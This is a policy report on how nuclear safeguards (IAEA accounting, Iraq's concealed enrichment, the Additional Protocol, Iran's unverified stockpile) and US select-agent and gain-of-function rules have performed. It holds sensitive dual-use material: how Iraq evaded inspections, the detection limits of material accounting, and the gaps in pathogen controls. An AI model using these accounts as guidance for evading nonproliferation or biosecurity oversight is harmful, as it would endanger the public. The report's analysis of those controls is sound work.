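Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. These members must also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that they do not divert nuclear material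 to weapons. Safeguards are meant to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to react, and to deter it by making detection likely.

### An audit of declared material

A government that joins the treaty lists its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors compare the plants' records with what they count, weigh and sample, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. For each period they calculate:

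material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the result is larger than measurement error can explain, somebody may have taken material. The agency judges amounts against a "significant quantity", which is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, including processing losses. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium.) Some critics think these amounts are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with about 1 kg.

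Accounting also gets weaker as plants get bigger. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. If the false alarm rate is set at 5%, a loss must reach about 3.3 standard errors, or some 260 kg, before an annual balance has a 95% chance of detecting it. That is more than thirty significant quantities, so inspectors at such plants rely heavily on cameras, seals and more frequent balances.

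Iraq had no such plant and exploited a simpler weakness. Although the agency had the formal right to check all nuclear material in a country, its inspectors went to agreed points in declared plants, on visits that the government knew about in advance.

### How Iraq passed its inspections

In the 1980s, Iraq's main declared holdings were two research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers worked towards a bomb in steps that these visits did not touch:

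1. They extracted uranium from phosphate ore at Al Qaim. This step needed no secrecy, because full accounting began only when uranium was pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich.
2. They purified it at an undeclared plant near Mosul, which broke the safeguards agreement.
3. They enriched it with calutrons, machines from the American bomb programme of the 1940s. A calutron sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 follows a curve about 0.6% tighter and lands in a separate collector. The engineers developed the machines at Tuwaitha, in buildings outside the inspectors' rounds, and installed more at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.
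4. Another team worked on gas centrifuges, a more efficient method of enrichment, with designs and parts from German engineers and firms.
5. Scientists at Al Atheer worked on the bomb itself.

Iraq irradiated undeclared uranium in one of the inspected reactors and separated a few grams of plutonium from it, yet the accounts of declared material balanced. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors found all the declared reactor fuel in place. By then, Iraq had started a crash plan to take the highly enriched uranium from that fuel and build a single bomb. With inspections six months apart, inspectors might have discovered this too late. The war of January 1991 stopped the work, and inspectors learned of the plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the programme, defected.

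Intelligence agencies had missed most of the programme too. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (Keaney and Cohen, 1993), a study for the US Air Force, the American target list at the start of the war included two nuclear sites, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Kay (1995), who led several of the inspections, describes some of the ways Iraq hid the programme in *Denial and Deception Practices of WMD Proliferators*. For example, Tarmiya had no security fence, and its power came through buried cables.

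After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, which no safeguards agreement had allowed. Iraq at first declared almost nothing new. In June 1991, inspectors followed up American intelligence about hidden equipment and photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a base near Fallujah, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme nine days later. In September, a team seized documents on bomb design, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. The audit had missed the plants meant to produce a bomb's worth of material, but Iraq had not yet made that much. It had produced less than a kilogram of enriched uranium at Tarmiya, far below weapons grade.

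### Looking for what nobody declared

Iraq was one of three cases that led to the changes, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. The others were South Africa, which revealed that it had built and dismantled a secret arsenal, and North Korea, whose declarations were inconsistent. The IAEA now had to verify the "correctness and completeness" of a country's declarations, a phrase its resolutions still use.

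In 1993 the agency began "93+2", a programme named for its two-year deadline to deliver proposals in time for the treaty's 1995 conference. Some changes needed no new legal authority, such as environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces in declared plants with cotton cloths. Enrichment and reprocessing release microscopic particles that stick to walls and are very hard to remove completely. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle, so if a plant is declared to enrich uranium to no more than 5%, one particle at 60% is enough reason to question the declaration.

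The changes that did need new authority went into the Additional Protocol, whose model text the agency's board approved in 1997. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes it as an agreement between the agency and a single country that widens the agency's access to information and sites. A country with a protocol must declare its uranium mines, its fuel-related research even where no nuclear material is present, its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also ask to take samples at other locations, though the government may offer another way to answer their questions. The Protocol therefore gives inspectors much less freedom than they had in Iraq after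 the war.

Under such rules, Iraq would have had to declare its centrifuge workshops and the rest of Tuwaitha, or lie about them and risk an inspection. Tarmiya would have been harder to detect, because inspectors would still have needed a reason to ask about it.

By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 countries with safeguards agreements had an additional protocol in force (IAEA, 2025). The other 47 include some important countries. The IAEA's official list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), has no entry for Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia or Syria. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, but never ratified it. Joining is voluntary, and Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a project of Hiroshima prefecture.

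### Who found the later programmes

Inspectors did their best work in North Korea, before the Protocol existed. In 1992 North Korea said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples and dated them by their americium content. Chemical separation removes americium, which then builds up again at a known rate as one plutonium isotope decays, so the amount present shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated several separations over several years. American satellite pictures then suggested that waste from the separations was hidden at two undeclared sites. When the agency demanded access to the sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the violation, but other governments did not manage to stop the programme.

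Outsiders were the first to reveal secret nuclear work in the other three countries. In August 2002, an Iranian exile group publicly identified an enrichment site at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak, both of which American intelligence had probably been watching. Inspectors visited the following year and found enriched uranium in swipe samples from Natanz and from a Tehran workshop where Iran had denied enriching any. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop. In 2009, American, British and French intelligence exposed another enrichment plant, Fordow.

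American and British intelligence agencies exposed Libya's nuclear programme, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. Libya gave up the programme that December, after months of secret talks, and inspectors then documented what it had bought. Israel found Syria's undeclared reactor and bombed it in September 2007. Inspectors reached the site nine months later, after Syria had cleared the rubble and put up a new building, but they still found processed uranium particles. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

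Sampling worked in these countries once inspectors got in, even after a clean-up. But the agency has little ability to find a hidden site without a tip. None of the four countries had a protocol in force when others exposed its programme, so these cases provide little evidence of how well the Protocol works where it applies. They do show that a voluntary rule can fail to cover the countries where it is most needed.

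South Korea is the clearest case in the Protocol's favour. Its protocol took effect in February 2004. That summer, while preparing its first declaration, the government told the agency that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. Nobody has publicly exposed a weapons programme in a country with a protocol in force. That could mean the Protocol deters cheating, or only that countries planning to cheat don't ratify it. Outsiders would struggle to tell which, because the agency can publish further details of its inspections only if its board and all the countries directly concerned agree, under confidentiality rules reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

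### Did the treaty slow the spread of the bomb?

In 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Of these, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and North Korea withdrew from it. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

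But Kennedy's fear is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty, and comparing members with non-members is flawed too. Governments that do not want nuclear weapons lose little by joining. If they are the ones that join, members will have fewer weapons programmes even if the treaty has no effect.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each government was to accept such commitments, and compared NPT members with non-members that looked similarly willing. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They suggest that the treaty works partly by giving governments more information about what their neighbours are doing, which makes cheating riskier, and partly by giving domestic opponents of nuclear weapons a commitment to appeal to.

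The correction depends on an accurate estimate of willingness. A government might readily sign treaties on trade or human rights and still want a bomb because of one dangerous neighbour. Few countries have seriously sought nuclear weapons, so coding a few cases differently can also change a result. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 quantitative studies, whose findings varied widely, and whether statistics can establish the treaty's effect at all. The treaty was also not the only pressure on would-be nuclear powers. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, credits the threat of American sanctions since the late 1970s with deterring countries that depended on the United States.

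The treaty probably reduced proliferation, since an effect remains in the best attempt to deal with the selection problem. It is unknown how much of the gap between 25 and nine the treaty explains. The statistics cannot separate the effect of the inspections from that of the promise itself, and they do not measure the effect of the 1997 revision.

### Did civilian help spread weapons?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises civilian nuclear technology to countries that agree not to build nuclear weapons, but some of that technology is useful for making bombs. India, which had not joined the treaty, used plutonium from a research reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it.

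In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined about 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed in the second half of the twentieth century. Countries that received more help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to acquire weapons, especially if they faced military threats. He argues that aid trains scientists and supplies equipment, which makes a bomb cheaper and quicker to build if a government later wants one.

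Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to that article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Causation can run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help. "Civilian help" also covers both training in nuclear medicine, which does little for a bomb-maker, and plants that separate plutonium, which do a great deal. Miller (2017) went further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finding that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. In his account, such programmes add technical capacity, but they also attract scrutiny and leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers who can cut it off.

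The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counts aid agreements, Miller counts power programmes, and most of the danger lies in a few kinds of equipment. Exporting countries reached roughly that conclusion after India's test, when they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrain sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. In the 1980s Iraq got round the rules by buying machine tools and components that the group's lists did not cover. In 1992 the group added such dual-use goods to its lists and required buyers to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. Part of the trade had already moved to the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea.

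### The bombing of Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha that was about to start up. Israel did not trust safeguards to keep Iraq from using the reactor to make plutonium. The strike stopped that reactor from producing material for a bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor created the weapons programme that inspectors later missed. Drawing on Iraqi documents and interviews with Iraqi scientists, she finds that before the strike Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no organised programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making one, because French technicians and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors would have been watching. After the strike, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret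 weapons effort, with far more money and staff. The strike forced that effort to rely on uranium enrichment, which was slower but which nobody outside Iraq was monitoring. She judges that a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

How much of this the strike caused depends on what Saddam would have done anyway. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, used captured Iraqi records to show that he was already talking in the late 1970s about nuclear weapons as cover for a conventional war against Israel. He might therefore have ordered a weapons programme without the attack, perhaps with Osirak as part of it. Braut-Hegghammer's sources are better on the programme's timing and organisation than on Saddam's intentions. The strike probably made the programme larger and more secret, but it is much less certain that it made Saddam want a bomb. Iraq's response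 may also not be typical, because nobody has shown that Syria rebuilt its programme after the 2007 strike there.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran now poses the same problem on a larger scale. Before June 2025, inspectors visited its plants almost daily. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in. A second war began in late February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed plants since the first attacks.

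The IAEA (2025) reported that some inspections elsewhere had resumed by November 2025. That month the agency's board passed a resolution urging Iran to cooperate fully, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed plants would resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that all field inspections stopped in February 2026 and restarted around the beginning of June, but only at the Bushehr power plant (Mehr News Agency, 2026).

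The agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, covers 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, an estimate from just before the first strikes. If all of it is at 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors do not know where it is or what condition it is in, and they have lost track of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". This reflects missing evidence and does not mean the agency has found a diversion. Before the 2025 war it had seen "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* (2025).

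In September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23–3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first time it had done so in twenty years. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely, because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any measure. The same article dates a finding of non-compliance over the refused access to June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* cites an earlier finding, on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began.

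Iran argues that it need not accept full inspections while the United States threatens to attack, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. The accusation is self-serving, but a government that expects an attack does have a reason to declare less, because declaring a plant gives its location to inspectors. Grossi has said that the 2025 strikes "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to build a bomb, but they also ended the monitoring that could have shown how long the delay was.

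The IAEA has never inspected Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026), Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began before they could. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in a network of tunnels, but its exact location is unconfirmed.

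## What did the US rules on dangerous pathogens do to research?

American rules on dangerous pathogens depend heavily on controlling who has access to them. Nuclear inspectors can check uranium stocks against records because a bomb takes kilograms of it, but pathogens multiply, so a thief needs only a smear from a culture plate, which an inventory would not show as missing. The rules are meant to deny access to people who would misuse pathogens while letting other scientists continue their work.

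The rules cover "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on a federal list that includes anthrax, Ebola, plague and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme together.

### From shipping rules to criminal penalties

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail on the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Keeping plague at home was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that required the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer (*Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*). The first list had 46 entries, according to *Trimming tiers* (2025), a Georgetown University study of the list. Laboratories had to register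 only if they sent or received a listed agent, so a laboratory that already had anthrax did not have to report it.

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. The PATRIOT Act, passed that October, barred several groups from handling select agents. These included people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. The act also made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful reason. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended registration to everyone who holds a select agent, added FBI checks, and set prison terms of up to five years for unregistered possession. The new rules took effect in 2003.

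A laboratory that wants to hold a select agent must now:

1. Apply with a list of the agents, rooms, people and planned experiments, and pass an inspection before it receives anything. Registration normally lasts three years.
2. Appoint an official who answers for compliance, and write plans for security, safety and emergencies.
3. Send everyone who will have access through an FBI records check, which also expires after three years.
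4. Keep an inventory and access records, and get approval before each transfer.
5. Get approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. (Limits on funding gain-of-function research are a separate policy.)
6. Report any theft, loss or release immediately.

Organisations must also file paperwork to change their registrations. In 2024 officials reviewed and approved 960 amendments, about four for each registered organisation, and more than half changed the description of a laboratory's work. The list also covers genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but not shorter sequences of concern, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Checks on DNA orders address that gap.

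### What the programme can count

At the end of 2024, the latest year reported, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had clearance, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025). In its checks that year, the FBI identified 18 people who could not have access. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had a mental condition that a court or similar body had ruled on. Four appealed and lost. The number of people denied access each year has stayed between 10 and 30 since 2015.

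None of the stated reasons for denial concerns terrorism, so the denials are weak evidence of how many would-be attackers the checks stopped. The checks may also deter dangerous people from applying, but no count includes those people.

Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses of select agents in 2024. Eight losses were record-keeping problems, and in the ninth the laboratory found the missing material. Laboratories also reported 273 releases, which include any exposure of a worker. Of these, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that identify a pathogen only after opening a patient's sample. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment, 876 (93%) worked at unregistered laboratories. None became ill. Most known exposures thus happen where nobody knows in advance that a select agent is present, so background checks and locked freezers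 cannot help.

The programme also reports that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and nobody in the general public has fallen ill, from select agent work in regulated laboratories. This claim does not cover workers who fell ill but survived, such as a researcher at Texas A&M University who caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning equipment in 2006. It also does not cover weakened strains that the rules exempt. One of these, a plague strain, killed Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, in 2009. He had an undiagnosed condition that made him vulnerable to it.

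### Fewer papers per dollar

The main attempt to measure the effect on science is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010). They compared the literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not on the list. They counted papers, authors and new authors, mapped which organisations published together, and divided the number of papers by US research funding. They also separated anthrax research that required live, virulent bacteria from research that did not.

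Most of the measures showed growth. After 2002, more papers appeared each year, more people wrote them, and new authors entered the field at a faster rate. More organisations took part, and they collaborated more. Work did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access to the pathogens, although the researchers had expected it to.

They found two negative effects. After the laws, authors entered and left select agent research at a higher rate, a change that did not occur in the *Klebsiella* literature. The number of papers per million dollars also fell, from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola, while the control hardly changed, according to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*.

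The rules probably explain only part of that increase. *Biodefense Research Two Decades Later* (Long and Marzi, 2021) describes how the government also put large sums into the same research after the anthrax letters. Spending on biodefence at the National Institutes of Health rose from about $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion a year by the middle of the decade. If funding for a field grows tenfold and its output doubles, papers per dollar fall by a factor of five, even with no new rules. New money goes partly to buildings, equipment and vaccine development, which produce few papers, and even ordinary grants take years to produce them. The earlier figure is also suspiciously low for work that needs special containment, so some of the early papers probably relied on funding that it leaves out.

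Comparison with *Klebsiella* cannot separate these explanations, because the rules did not cover it and research on it did not share in the surge in funding. A better control would be a pathogen that stayed off the list but whose research received biodefence money, such as dengue virus.

Interviews suggest that the rules made research slower and more expensive. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that some researchers thought paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that others were spending research money on guards, cameras and walls. If work took twice as long, that could explain much of the Ebola result but not the larger fall for anthrax. Casman singled out the requirement to record exact volumes even when moving drops between containers. Such records make sense for plutonium but are of little use for tracking material that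 can regrow overnight.

The evidence on foreign collaboration is mixed. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited it, but Dias and colleagues found that joint papers between American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola and fell only for anthrax work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. That decline is surprising because the rules restricted possession of dangerous pathogens. Scientists may have avoided anything connected with anthrax, or the new American funding may have changed whom they worked with.

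### Samples destroyed and careers cut short

The evidence that the rules discouraged individual scientists is mostly anecdotal. John Galgiani, who studied Valley fever at the University of Arizona, depended on hospital laboratories for samples of the fungus that causes it. The fungus was then on the list of select agents, the pathogens the rules restricted, and some laboratories began destroying samples to avoid the work of sending them, according to The Scientist's *Select Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research*. Anyone could already find the fungus in the soil of the American Southwest, where people catch Valley fever by breathing in dust. Regulators removed it from the list in 2012.

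The best-known destruction of a collection is harder to blame on the rules. In October 2001, about two weeks before the PATRIOT Act became law, Iowa State University sterilised its decades-old anthrax strains out of fear and because of the cost of guards.

Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that getting into a maximum-containment laboratory took her about a month in 1998, and that by 2010 newcomers waited six to nine months to enter even a lower-level one. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier, whose body had gone to a German research institute for study. She attributed such delays partly to other countries having copied the American rules. Some of the burden came from her own employer, the Defense Department. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that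 the department adds stricter requirements of its own.

Criminal cases probably frightened more people than they directly affected. Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed. He faced prison and got a record that threatened his hopes of a military career, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials missing, which led to a large FBI investigation. A jury later acquitted him of most of the plague-related charges but convicted him over a shipment to Tanzania and his handling of research contracts, and he went to prison.

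The Butler case gave other scientists a reason not to report missing vials, even though the rules rely on self-reporting. Texas A&M did not report its 2006 infection until a year later, after a campaign group had obtained records of it. CDC then suspended the university's select agent research, and the university paid a $1 million fine. Punishing concealment more harshly than accidents should encourage reporting, but only if laboratories expect someone to discover the concealment.

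The rules could also leave society more vulnerable by deterring research on vaccines and treatments, an argument that *Pathogen Security*, a review of these policies, credits to the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman. The growth in papers and authors after 2002 is evidence against a general retreat from the field, but funding drove much of that growth, and nobody knows how much more research the same money would have bought under lighter rules.

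### The insider problem and the top tier

In August 2008 the FBI announced that Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He had killed himself days earlier, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academies panel concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had authorised access and kept it for years after the new background checks began, because a search of criminal and immigration records did not identify him as a threat.

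Some officials wanted much closer screening of scientists. In 2009 the government's biosecurity advisory board argued against a national programme of this kind, because there was little evidence that screening could predict who was dangerous. The list of regulated agents had grown to 79 entries by 2008, and laboratories complained that it treated minor threats like major ones.

In July 2010 President Obama addressed both problems with an executive order directing agencies to identify the most dangerous agents, consider shortening the list and improve personnel checks. The resulting 2012 rules cut the list to 66 entries and put 13 of them, including anthrax and Ebola, in a new "Tier 1". Laboratories must assess people's suitability before giving them access to Tier 1 agents and keep watching for warning signs afterwards. They also need extra physical barriers, intrusion alarms and yearly briefings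 on insider threats.

This reform removed burdens for some scientists and added them for others. Anthrax and Ebola, the two pathogens that Dias and colleagues had studied, became harder to work with. By 2024, 119 of the 230 registered organisations held permission for Tier 1 agents and so had to meet the extra requirements. No one knows whether the suitability assessments have stopped an attacker. *Trimming tiers* points out that no mechanism exists to evaluate whether the rules reduce risk. Pandora Report's *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2018) proposed a framework for estimating the costs to research before adopting a policy and collecting data on them afterwards, but it would not measure the policy's benefits.

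### Live anthrax from approved laboratories

In June 2014 the CDC, which helps to enforce the rules, failed to follow safe practice at its own high-security laboratory in Atlanta. Staff treated anthrax bacteria with acid, checked a sample for growth after a day, saw none, and sent the material to colleagues in less protected laboratories. They discovered the mistake about a week later, when bacteria had grown on test plates that someone had left in the incubator because of a faulty steriliser door. Dozens of employees may have been in contact with live anthrax, but none became ill.

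Weeks later, workers clearing a government storeroom in Bethesda, Maryland, found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, some of it still alive. The building was not authorized to hold smallpox. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a training company's summary of a federal notice from September 2026, reports at least 100 such discoveries at unregistered facilities since 2003.

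A larger failure emerged in May 2015, when a private laboratory in Maryland grew anthrax from a supposedly dead sample. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that irradiated spores to kill them and shipped them for testing detection equipment. When the Defense Department rechecked 33 batches that Dugway still held, 17 contained live spores. Dugway had sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

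Once a laboratory declared a sample dead, the rules no longer treated it as a select agent, so it could travel by ordinary courier to people without clearance. This left a gap, because the safeguards of registration and transfer permits relied on each laboratory to design its own test of whether a sample was dead.

GAO looked for similar cases when preparing *Improved Oversight of Dangerous Pathogens Needed to Mitigate Risk* (2016). The programme knew of ten incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely, and GAO found 11 more. The true number is unknown because the reporting form had no question about such failures. *Coordinated Actions Needed to Enhance the Select Agent Program's Oversight of Hazardous Pathogens* (GAO, 2017) found that the programme was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw, since both its parent agencies run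 some of them. Experts and laboratory staff told GAO that inspectors spent too much time counting vials, which left less time for safety.

Wolinetz (2024) said in Senate testimony that the White House ordered two reviews of the system after the 2014 incidents. Rules issued in January 2017 closed much of the gap by requiring laboratories to prove that their method of killing a pathogen works, test the results and keep a certificate with the material. In 2018 the programme also published a joint strategic plan, as GAO had recommended. It now publishes yearly figures on how quickly it finishes inspection reports. In 2025 it issued 88% of 164 final reports within its target of 30 working days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2026). These figures measure administrative speed and would not have revealed that Dugway was mailing live spores.

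### A list that is hard to leave

Officials must review the list every two years, but the latest review took almost five. The Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS, published the first notice in March 2020 and the final rule in December 2024 (*Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication*, 2024). CDC left other proposed changes to the regulations for a separate decision (*Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review*, 2024).

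*Trimming tiers* argues that the list is slow to change partly because the rules discourage research on listed agents, which delays evidence that might justify removing one. Tier 1 has changed only twice since 2012, and both changes added an agent, most recently Nipah virus. Scientists who want an exemption for a weakened strain must show that it is harmless, but they may need clearance to do the experiments that would show this, as a member of the biosecurity advisory board complained in The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review*. In 2024 the programme received one new exemption request, for a weakened African swine fever virus that is the basis of a pig vaccine in Vietnam, and refused it. There is a case for caution, because live vaccine strains can sometimes regain virulence.

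The latest review removed five agents from the list, effective January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). Three are species of *Brucella*, the type of bacteria that caused the Texas A&M infection. The others are African horse sickness virus and a mould that attacks maize. APHIS expects the change to speed up work on vaccines and diagnostic tests. The recommended laboratory precautions for *Brucella* stay the same.

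No published data yet show whether more laboratories have taken up *Brucella* research. The change will also distort the programme's statistics. In 2024 the three species accounted for 28% of the select agents that laboratories reported to CDC from human samples. Hospital workers will still be exposed to the bacteria, but these exposures will no longer count as releases of a select agent, so the number of reported releases should fall even if safety does not improve.

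## What did halts on gain-of-function research achieve?

The select agent rules control who may hold a dangerous pathogen, but a cleared scientist may still do most experiments with it. Since 2012, flu researchers and then the US government have tried to stop the riskiest gain-of-function experiments. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, such as adapting a flu strain to grow faster in eggs for vaccine production. The dispute is over work that could make a pathogen more dangerous, so the effect of each halt has depended on how that work was defined and who applied the definition.

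### Bird flu in ferrets

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The altered viruses did not kill the ferrets that caught them through the air, but nobody knew how they would affect people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had helped pay for both projects.

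In December 2011 the government's biosecurity advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods. A month later 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt, which covered only work to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. It lasted a year, as The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts. The researchers enforced the halt themselves, and nobody published a count of the experiments it stopped.

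The halt gave governments time to discuss the problem, but it changed little about the research that had caused alarm. The board dropped its objection in March 2012, both papers appeared in full by June, and the researchers resumed work in January 2013. During the halt, the US government issued its first oversight policy for "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that someone could easily misuse. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins.

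### The pause of October 2014

In 2014, a few months after live anthrax and forgotten smallpox were found in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered work that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or help them spread among mammals by respiratory droplets, according to the NIH statement in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. Officials also asked laboratories to pause experiments already under way. Kawaoka told a reporter that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about current ones, according to NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014).

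NIH decided which of its own grants the pause covered, and it could exempt work that was urgent for public health or national security. When the pause ended, NIH officials said the agency had first stopped 21 projects and later let 10 continue. It released the first of these within about two months, including projects to develop animal models of MERS. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists who want to test a drug in mice must alter either the mouse or the virus, and adapting the virus to mice gives it a new function. An earlier mouse-adapted SARS strain helped researchers show in 2017 that remdesivir, later a treatment for Covid-19, worked against coronaviruses in animals.

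NIH released almost half of the projects, which suggests that the wording covered a good deal of work officials had not meant to stop. The releases also show that an exemption process can correct such errors fairly quickly.

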